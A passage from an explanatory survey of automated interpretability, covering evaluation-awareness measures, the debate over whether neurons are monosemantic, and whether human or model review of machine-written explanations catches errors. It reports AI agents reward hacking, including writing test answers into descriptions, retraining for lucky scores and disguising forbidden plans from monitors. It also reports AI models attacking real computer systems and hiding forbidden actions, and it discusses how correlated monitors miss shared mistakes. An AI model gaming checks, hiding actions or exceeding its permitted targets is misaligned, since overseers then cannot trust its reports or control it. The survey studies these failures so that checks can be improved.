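If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, the method would wrongly mark 5% of responses. If one token in 100 carried a real sign of awareness, the method would still miss about 60% of such responses. The background rate of two out of 50 is also a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

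The measure behaved as expected when used for comparisons. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised it, steering the model away lowered it, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tested. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the written remarks didn't mention evaluation awareness.

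Šekrst and Geld argue that none of this shows that the model holds a belief. An activation that only tracked artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. An auditor may still find the activation useful, because in either case it would be a warning that the test differs from ordinary use.

Researchers can know that a model has recognised a test without knowing how this distorts the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a high rate of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, obeyed warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is watching. OpenAI also uses AI agents to draw out misbehaviour, alongside fixed tests and observation of models in training and use.

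The computation required limits how widely auditors can apply a natural language autoencoder. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Real audits often involve longer transcripts, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical to cover in full, so auditors have to choose which parts to read. Each autoencoder also covers only one layer.

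### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further towards this kind of work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team had mainly tried to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it shifted towards research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of detail. Its current aims include monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

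One reason Lindsey gives is recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

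This makes activation readers more necessary but also harder to check. Researchers can compare a description with a model's reasoning only if the model writes that reasoning down. Otherwise, they have to rely on evidence that takes longer to gather, such as the training examples that explained the Russian answers.

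## Judging claims that most of a network has been understood

Seven weeks before Anthropic announced its new priorities, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026, later revised) that a full explanation of neural networks may be much closer than the field had assumed. He claims that most neurons in modern models have one main function. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 neuron-labelling project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

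Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and it has not been peer reviewed. It still drew an enormous reaction. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might go down as a major moment in scientific history. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) is also hopeful, but warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about his result and wrong about what it means.

### Two explanations for a neuron with several meanings

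Cammarata thinks researchers mistook a different process for superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He calls this process recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gradually branches into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

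Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data, and now judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things.

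That experiment tests a prediction on which the two explanations differ, so it is more informative than rereading old examples. But it covers only one family of image models, and other work on InceptionV1 supports the opposite conclusion. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the model's early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The splitting alone is weak evidence, because an autoencoder could also split a neuron for cars into parts for different kinds of car. However, Gorton also found curve detectors that nobody could see by examining single neurons, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that neurons are the natural units.

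Disproving superposition also wouldn't show that each neuron responds to only one concept. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, a network with two neurons could represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). It has as many neurons as concepts, so it doesn't need superposition, but its first neuron responds to both cats and cars.

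### The cat and car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it a textbook example, now says that the faces and car fronts share a V shape.

Cammarata noticed this, not an AI agent. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and asking, for once, what single thing they might share. The answer seemed obvious, and he told MIT Technology Review that it took about five seconds to find, after thousands of hours of studying the model. He recommends trying to describe a neuron without groups of nouns, since "cats and cars" sounds like two things and "V shape" sounds like one.

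AI mainly contributes scale. A person can have a good idea about one neuron in five seconds, but nobody can look at every neuron in a large model. Cammarata describes a way of working in which researchers look at neurons and circuits, and agents run large numbers of experiments to test explanations of them.

Asking what one thing the images share assumes that there is one. An inventive person could probably find something in common between many pairs of unrelated images. The V-shape explanation therefore needs to predict how the neuron responds to other images, and it has had some success. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to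 a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The dobermann is particularly useful because a neuron for animal faces should have responded to it.

On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This leaves open how much of the neuron's activity the shape explains. If a plain V activates the neuron much less than a cat's face does, "V shape" is a correct but incomplete description. Researchers could measure this by editing the images, as MAIA did when it added a bow tie to a face.

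A neuron in a language model gives clearer evidence that seemingly unrelated responses can have a single explanation. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. In another passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata reports that he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. This match is much less likely to be a coincidence than a loose resemblance between two pictures.

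### What the percentages count

The table shows the figures behind the claim that most neurons are now interpretable. The result for 500 GPT-2 XL neurons comes from Hindustan Times, and the others from Cammarata.

| Audit | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | Neurons that were interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
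| Cammarata with AI tools, 2026 | A random 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
| Goodfire, 2026 (preliminary) | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

In the Qwen audit, another 7% or so of poles had two related jobs, and Goodfire did not yet understand 2–4%. Cammarata says his team found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

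A neuron pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Modern language models often compute a neuron's activation *a* by multiplying two numbers, both of which depend on the input **x**:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_u\cdot\mathbf{x}),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The network learns the weights in the lists **w**<sub>g</sub> and **w**<sub>u</sub>. SiLU can be large when it is positive but never falls below about −0.28, so the sign of a strong activation normally depends on the number SiLU is multiplied by. A neuron could therefore be strongly positive for legal terms and strongly negative for cooking. Such a neuron has two roles, but only one at each pole if its positive and negative activations are counted separately.

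If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single job at each pole, and those two jobs may still differ. GPT-2's neurons use an older formula whose outputs barely go below zero, so counting poles instead of neurons would make little difference there. The difference between 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen therefore reflects both a change of model and a change from counting neurons to counting poles.

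The 1.7% and 70% figures for GPT-2 XL aren't directly comparable either, even though they describe the same model. In 2023, a neuron with one clear meaning would still fail if GPT-4's label predicted its activations badly. In 2026, the neuron had to have one main meaning, which someone can accept without a label precise enough to predict much. Better tools surely explain part of the rise, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Thezvi also says 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable.

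### Sampling error and the meaning of "one main job"

The sample of 500 neurons is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. If the judgements are right, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole network is

$$0.70\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{500}}\approx0.70\pm0.04$$

or about 66% to 74%. A sample of 5,000 would narrow this to between 68.7% and 71.3%.

A larger sample wouldn't help if the judge is too generous. Suppose the judge accepts every neuron that meets a strict definition of "one main job", and also a share *f* of those that don't. If the judge accepts 70% altogether, the share that really meets the definition is

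$$\pi=\frac{0.70-f}{1-f}$$

With *f* = 0.12, the true share is 66%, so a judge that wrongly accepts about one in eight of the other neurons inflates the result by as much as the full margin of sampling error below 70%. With *f* = 0.5, the true share is 40%. If the judge is too strict instead, the true share is higher than 70%.

Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the Qwen figures depend on how far down the range of activations he looks and on what he counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to related subjects, such as MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could reasonably describe either neuron as responding to one subject and things related to it, or to several subjects.

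When he counts only strong activations and asks whether each neuron is an arbitrary mixture, closer to 97% of neurons are not, though the samples are small. This test is easier to pass because a neuron with two related functions doesn't count as an arbitrary mixture.

Liu and colleagues assume that polysemantic neurons are widespread, and they used a method designed to separate meanings. Their results give a very different impression. For example, they gave one Llama neuron three labels about towns, which Cammarata could fairly count as one job. The models differ, so the results don't strictly conflict, but much of the disagreement may be about when to group meanings together.

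### Measuring what a neuron does

The technical companion paper promised in the essay appeared on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire and co-written by Cammarata, studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its results therefore support the general claim but don't test the 70% or 90% figures.

They ask what a neuron does, rather than what the texts that activate it have in common. For each of the neuron's activations, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected, and they group similar patterns into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with a far greater causal effect than the others.

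This makes the count depend less on whether a person sees a resemblance, but someone still has to decide how similar two patterns must be to share a mode. Tigges and colleagues note that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on what counts as one concept, and they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They also tested whether weak activations can be ignored. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in these neurons raised its prediction error by 2.9%. This average increase is small for such a large cut, which partly justifies judging neurons mainly by their strong activations. But the cut could still seriously damage a rare behaviour without raising the average much, and safety auditors are often looking for rare behaviours.

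Agents then ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron for other models to use. Given the description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but this was the easy version of the test, which uses random text for comparison.

The simulation result is more impressive. Removing a neuron damages the subject model's predictions, and the researchers tried to repair this damage with activations that a model had simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A vague description would be unlikely to achieve this, because repairing the predictions requires roughly the right activation on the right token. Using the agents' descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This confirms that a description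 identifies a real trigger, though the neuron may have others.

Independent research also supports working with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. Sparsity means that a few units are enough to account for a computation. This makes neurons practical to study, but each neuron may still have more than one meaning.

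### From neurons to the whole network

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A post that thezvi quotes lists Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, among the specialists who thought the essay was merely fine, while many of the most excited readers worked outside the field.

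Cammarata responds to the complaint about loose criteria by arguing that little depends on them. He thinks a single score is unimportant and included one because early reviewers felt lost without it. For him, the important question is why several things share a neuron. If they are related, researchers can work with the neuron whether they count one function or three. He also blames poor tools for some apparent mixtures. One tool found unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, so it did not detect that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

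This answer is reasonable for someone deciding whether to study neurons, but less satisfactory for someone relying on the 90% figure. "Related" also needs a definition, since a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas. Cammarata can check a chain by watching the neuron grow during training. If "diy" appeared before "do it yourself", that would support his account, but a meaning that appeared with no link to the earlier ones would count against it.

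Nanda also objects that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, so correct labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal the plan.

A small share of unexplained poles can also leave many computations only partly understood. Suppose 3% of poles are unexplained and a computation uses 20 poles, chosen independently. The chance that researchers understand all 20 is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. For 100 poles it is 5%. Thezvi quotes Cammarata's reason for expecting better: understanding one part of a network narrows down the possible explanations for the rest, as in a jigsaw puzzle. If so, researchers could often work out an unexplained part from the parts around it. But a wrong label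 could also spread mistakes by making other wrong labels look plausible.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). This doesn't have to contradict Cammarata's 90%, since a person could name nearly every part in an engine and still be unable to say how it runs. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.

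### A test that could settle the figure

The dispute about neurons, at least, is one that an experiment could largely resolve. It would need four things that the headline percentages alone don't provide:

1. Fixed criteria. Before looking at any neurons, the researchers write down what counts as one job, which activations they will include, and whether they are counting neurons or poles. They should include examples of borderline cases, such as the Trump neuron and the MAGA hats.
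2. Random units. The researchers mix 500 neurons with 500 random directions, each a random combination of neurons from the same layer. If neurons are the network's natural units, they should pass much more often. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study, and the count of single-job neurons needs the same control, as autoencoder labels need random networks.
3. Blind judges. At least two people or models judge each unit without knowing whether it is a neuron or a random direction. People who didn't develop the theory should do some of the judging, and the researchers should report how often the judges agree.
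4. Prediction on new text. A different model uses each description to predict activations in passages that played no part in writing it. These should include near misses and weak activations as well as random text.

The random directions would also give a rough idea of how generous the judges are. If judges accepted 70% of neurons and 40% of random directions, using 0.4 for *f* in the formula above would reduce the estimate for neurons to 50%. This correction is approximate, because a random direction may be easier or harder to explain than a polysemantic neuron, and some random directions may really have a single meaning.

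The experiment wouldn't need to be larger than Cammarata's sample. With 500 units of each kind, the 95% margin of error on a gap between 70% and 40% is about six percentage points. If neurons and random directions passed about equally often, the high percentages would mostly reflect the judges' ability to find a common theme.

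## How people check the results and whether the checking works

Like the test with random directions, a human check on automated interpretability is informative only if the person would have rejected a bad result. That depends partly on which stage of the process they check.

### Where people can intervene

| Point | What a person does | What the check can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
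| Choice of units | Picks the model, layer, features or circuit | A study of the wrong part of the network | Anything outside the chosen part |
| Success measure | Picks the score and inspects the test cases | Tests that a system can pass without a good explanation | Loopholes that appear only when an agent starts to optimise the score |
| Sample of labels | Compares labels with the raw passages or images | Common errors, or a pipeline that is broken throughout | Rare errors, and bad labels outside the sample |
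| Agent transcripts | Reads which experiments an agent ran, and why | Skipped tests, invented results and cheating | Evidence that the agent never looked for |
| Final claim | Decides what the results show | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Errors that the summary leaves out |

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce misbehaviour in language models. Thirty runs began with an idea from an experienced human researcher, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The choice of measure mattered more, because agents that optimised a single benchmark didn't find methods that worked more generally.

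### The case that people are the bottleneck

Some researchers argue that human attention now limits the pace of interpretability, so models must take over judging as well as labelling. Haklay and colleagues make this case for circuits, and use their swap test to try to judge results without human supervision. Chen and colleagues say the same of work on known kinds of misbehaviour, where researchers have to propose a fix, run the experiment and check that it generalises. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also opens with the question of how such research can keep up with rapidly improving models.

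A standard formula from computing shows why a small amount of human work can matter so much. If people keep a share *h* of the original work and machines do the rest *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

Suppose checking used to take 5% of the time. Even if agents do the other 95% a thousand times faster, the whole process becomes only about 20 times faster. Any further gain has to come from faster checking.

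This position doesn't require model judges to be perfect, because human judges make mistakes too, and even experts can publish wrong explanations. A model applies the same instructions to every label and doesn't get tired, and researchers can test it on thousands of cases before relying on it. If its judgements are about as accurate as a person's, requiring a person slows the work without improving it.

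### The case that human approval is a formality

The opposite worry is that people already approve work they can't verify. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), makes the most developed version of this argument. It covers alignment research as a whole, including the evidence that research takes from inside models.

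Some researchers distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People struggle to define a bus, for example, but reliably recognise one in a picture. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

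On these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to have more trouble with AI research than with human research. One reason is that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. For example, a labelling model might make 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer might catch only the obvious ones, or 80% of the total. After training on the reviewer's decisions, the model may make only the 20 subtle mistakes. Its labels are better, but the reviewer catches none of the remaining mistakes and may conclude that there are none.

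Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Large volumes of output put reviewers under pressure to work quickly, and some future arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

Even if every result is correct, people can combine them badly. Suppose ten papers each find evidence that a model is safe, but all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave. A reviewer who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that research could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong.

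None of this requires dishonest agents, though a labelling model might also mislead people on purpose.

The amount of work that people only review is growing. According to Scripps News, Anthropic says Claude now "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude takes a task from a general prompt to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves it. About 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering work at the company at once. Nobody could read everything that so many agents produce, though these figures don't show that the reviews are careless.

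After Claude models recently broke into real computer systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty security exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets. The audits examined whole models rather than labels for features, but they are among the checks that interpretability is supposed to strengthen.

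### How well people judge labels

Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples and general principles and don't measure how often reviewers approve bad interpretability work. A few studies do measure how well people judge or use labels, mostly for image models.

Some of these studies gave people too easy a task. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an early method for labelling neurons in image models, had three raters per neuron compare its label with the ten images that activated the neuron most strongly. On average, the raters agreed with the labels. But raters who see only strongly activating examples can't tell when a label is too broad, as the "don't stop" neuron showed.

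In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted raters to test labels against all kinds of images, but asking three people about every image in their test set would cost around $600 per label. The raters they hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk also made mistakes about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards.

That error rate causes serious trouble when a concept is rare. Let β be the share of images that contain the concept and η the raters' error rate. If *k* raters all say the concept is present and their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is

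$$P=\frac{(1-\eta)^k\,\beta}{(1-\eta)^k\,\beta+\eta^k\,(1-\beta)}$$

If a concept is present in 1% of cases (β = 0.01) and raters are wrong 13% of the time (η = 0.13), one "yes" gives a 6% probability that the concept is present. Two give 31%, and three give 75%. A single rater's "yes" is therefore weak evidence that a rare concept is present.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost of checking a label to $0.72, or $720 for 1,000 labels. They used the vision model SigLIP to find the most informative images, corrected for that selection, and had two raters judge 90 images each. At that price, checking the roughly 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost about $8.6 million, although text would probably take longer to judge than images.

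This weakens the argument that human attention is a bottleneck. Researchers can measure the average quality of a labelling method by checking a modest sample of labels, though limited attention still prevents them from checking every label.

People can also use good labels to tell similar texts apart. In *SAEExplainer*'s test with pairs of such texts, three annotators using labels from the best method averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, compared with 25 for guessing. They were wrong about one time in eight, and the test doesn't show whether the labels or the annotators caused the errors.

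In a small study, a language model predicted the activations of image features better than people did. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked 16 people to work out what two features responded to and then predict their activations on other images. Google's language model Gemma did the same task from written captions. For a feature that responded to branches, Gemma's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the true activations, compared with an average of 0.51 for people. For a water feature, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.63.

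Most people correctly identified the branches and the water, so the predictions seem to have been the harder part. The predictions also varied widely between people. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues take this as evidence that the automated score reflects human judgement. But with only two features and such a wide interval, the score could reflect that judgement closely or hardly at all.

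These results support using models for some of the judging, but they don't show that human checks are pointless. People have caught major faults by looking at raw evidence. For instance, SAEVerbalizer reports that people read the passages behind a sample of the published labels and found most of the labels unusable. Someone who had seen only the labels could not have discovered this. The argument that human review is a formality is therefore strongest where reviewers see only a summary.

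Some researchers treat machine-written labels with caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, uses Neuronpedia's labels as a cross-check, not as correct answers. But its own labels also come from strongly activating examples, as Neuronpedia's often do. If those examples are misleading, both labels may contain the same mistake, and the cross-check will appear to confirm it.

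### What a clean sample of 300 labels shows

Suppose a careful reviewer checks 300 random labels from the dictionary of 34 million features and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all labels were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01$$

The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong. With 34 million labels, up to about 340,000 could still be wrong, or about 120,000 if only the 12 million live features have labels.

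The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad label. If the reviewer notices only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to about 0.01/*s*. If the reviewer misses half and finds no errors in the sample, the error rate could still be 2%, or 680,000 wrong labels.

The sample is even less informative about rare features that matter for safety. If 1,000 of the 34 million features were important warning signs, a sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them, so the reviewer would almost certainly not notice if all 1,000 labels were wrong.

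Checking a much larger random sample would be inefficient. To show with the same confidence that no more than 1,000 labels in the whole dictionary are wrong, the reviewer would have to check about 102,000 randomly chosen labels without finding an error, which would take 1,700 hours at a minute each. Checking the 1,000 important labels directly would take 17 hours, if someone knew which they were.

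### When the explainer, scorer and judge are similar

Replacing a tired reviewer with several model judges helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If two judges each miss a bad label with probability *m*, and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

When two judges each miss 10% of bad labels (*m* = 10%) and their errors are independent, 1% of bad labels get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the figure rises to 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second judge catches nothing the first missed, and the figure is 10%.

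Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights, training data and training methods as reasons why language models might make the same mistakes. Suppose a feature responds to "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy", and an explainer concludes that it responds to the idea of protection. A scorer and a judge that also pay more attention to meaning than to spelling may both find this plausible. Their agreement would then mostly reflect that shared tendency. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how strongly correlated these mistakes are, so the formula shows only how much the correlation could matter.

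Using different models to write and test labels may not catch errors if the models rely on the same evidence. In Chiaburu and colleagues' system, a captioning model describes parts of each image, and Gemma reads those captions both to write a label and to predict activations. If the captioner consistently described glass as water, Gemma could label a glass feature "water" and then predict its activations correctly from other mistaken captions, so the false label would get a high score.

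As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero. This shows that the score depends on the captions, but it can't reveal consistent errors in them, which someone would have to find by looking at the images.

In Oikarinen and colleagues' study, human ratings provided a partly independent test of labelling methods. The best method learned from SigLIP, a model the researchers also used to choose images for the raters, to grade the methods in an automated test and, in one version of the analysis, to adjust the human ratings. The method could have won simply because the evaluation relied on the model it had learned from. But it also came first when the researchers calculated the scores without SigLIP's adjustment, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, although SigLIP still influenced which images people saw.

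### A model in place of the human reader

*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the National University of Singapore, removes the human reader from the main loop. A coding agent designs statistical models that are meant to be easy for other AI agents to understand. These models predict numbers from tables of data, so they are much simpler than language models, but the risks of letting an AI model judge explanations are similar.

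Each statistical model has to print a description of itself. A language model reads only this description and answers questions about how the statistical model behaves. In one test, the description includes the equation

$$y=2.98x_0+1.97x_1+0.03x_2+0.01$$

and the reader has to calculate the prediction for *x*₀ = 2 with the other inputs at zero, which is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, or what value of *x*₀ would produce a given prediction. The interpretability score is the share of questions that the reader answers correctly.

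The coding agent saw its score on 43 tests and kept changing its design to improve both this score and the accuracy of its predictions. Singh and colleagues held back another 157 tests for a final check. They also told the agent not to write the answers to the tests into the descriptions.

Some of the resulting models did this anyway. They scored well on the 43 visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones, most noticeably in a run with OpenAI's Codex on its highest effort setting. When the researchers read the suspicious descriptions, they often found answers to the visible tests. This is called reward hacking, because the agent raised its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

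The researchers used the hidden tests to decide where to look, then read the descriptions to find out what had happened. They didn't have to read every description to find the problem, but they needed tests that the agent hadn't seen and access to the descriptions.

Most of the other models kept their advantage on the hidden tests. After Singh and colleagues removed the suspicious group, scores on the two sets of tests correlated at 0.65 across 228 models. This correlation somewhat overstates how reliable the score is, because the researchers removed the models whose results differed most between the two sets. A separate data analysis benchmark provides better evidence. Access to ten of the new models improved the work of four AI agents on that benchmark by 8% to 73%. A language model graded this work too, but it could compare each analysis with one by human experts.

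Using a different language model to read the descriptions gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85, so the result doesn't depend on one particular model. It doesn't show that people would understand the descriptions, which Singh and colleagues say remains unclear.

A readable description may also differ from the model it describes. One successful design prints a simple slope for each input but predicts with a more complicated formula. A reader can answer many questions correctly from such a summary without knowing exactly what the model does. Neuron labels carry the same risk when an agent optimises them for a scorer.

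### A task with an objective measure

Chen and colleagues chose a task where success is measured by benchmarks rather than a person's impression. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

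The researchers did most of the human checking before the agents started. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. The agents never saw the test questions, and the system kept one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour completely hidden from them.

Before each training run, the agent also had to write a short paper describing its method. The system froze this paper so that the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the result. Monitors built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the code for forbidden shortcuts and checked that the paper described the method accurately.

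The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas on all seven kinds for which researchers had submitted any. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans is unfair, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

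After the runs, an automated monitor scanned the transcripts for all 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It flagged 39 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some methods fell into more than one category. None of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported as their best.

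The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the models caught. The agents, the code monitor and the final reviewer all used Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have overlooked the same things. If the monitoring caught half the cases, the true rate would be about 5%.

A human check could reduce this uncertainty. If someone read 300 random transcripts from the 1,562 that the monitor had cleared and found no cheating, the monitor probably missed no more than about 14 cases in the full set. A clean sample of 300 is much more useful here than in a dictionary of 34 million labels, where an error rate of 1% would still mean 340,000 wrong labels. But checking a transcript would take far longer than checking a label, since the transcripts are so long that even the monitor had to read them in pieces.

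An objective measure can also be too weak to catch a problem. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its test of whether models follow instructions could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed even though their scores on that test fell, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse in general abilities, not as showing that they stayed the same.

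They also limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Another version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Language models grade some of these benchmarks and conduct the audits, so even this task relies partly on model judgement.

### Where interpretability belongs

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason to start with measurable tasks. Interpretability includes some questions whose answers a benchmark can check and others that a person has to check, and an agent's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in the second kind.

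| Question | What settles it | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method reduce flattery on new questions? | Benchmark scores | The benchmark doesn't represent ordinary use |
| Does a label predict when a feature activates? | Recorded activations | The test passages are too easy |
| Does the label describe what the feature does? | Causal interventions, and a judgement about what they show | The judge accepts a vague or incomplete description |
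| Do the explanations show that a model is safe? | A judgement about many related results | The results share a mistaken assumption |

Predicting activations resembles Chen and colleagues' task because a program can compare each prediction with a recorded number. People still have to choose the passages and set a passing score. Many scores change with the choice of passages, which makes a passing score harder to set.

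A program can measure how an intervention changes a model's output, but someone has to decide whether the label's meaning covers the change. Experts can apply different criteria to the same activations, as in the dispute over how many neurons have one main job.

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about questions like the last one in the table. People can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see what happens, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence. They would still have to make that judgement even with thousands of accurate labels. It therefore makes sense to automate the prediction tests first and to ask for stronger evidence as the claims become broader.

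### Checks that can fail

A check is useful only if some possible result would make people reject the work, and they should write down that result before they begin. The following procedure is for a team that wants to rely on machine-written explanations.

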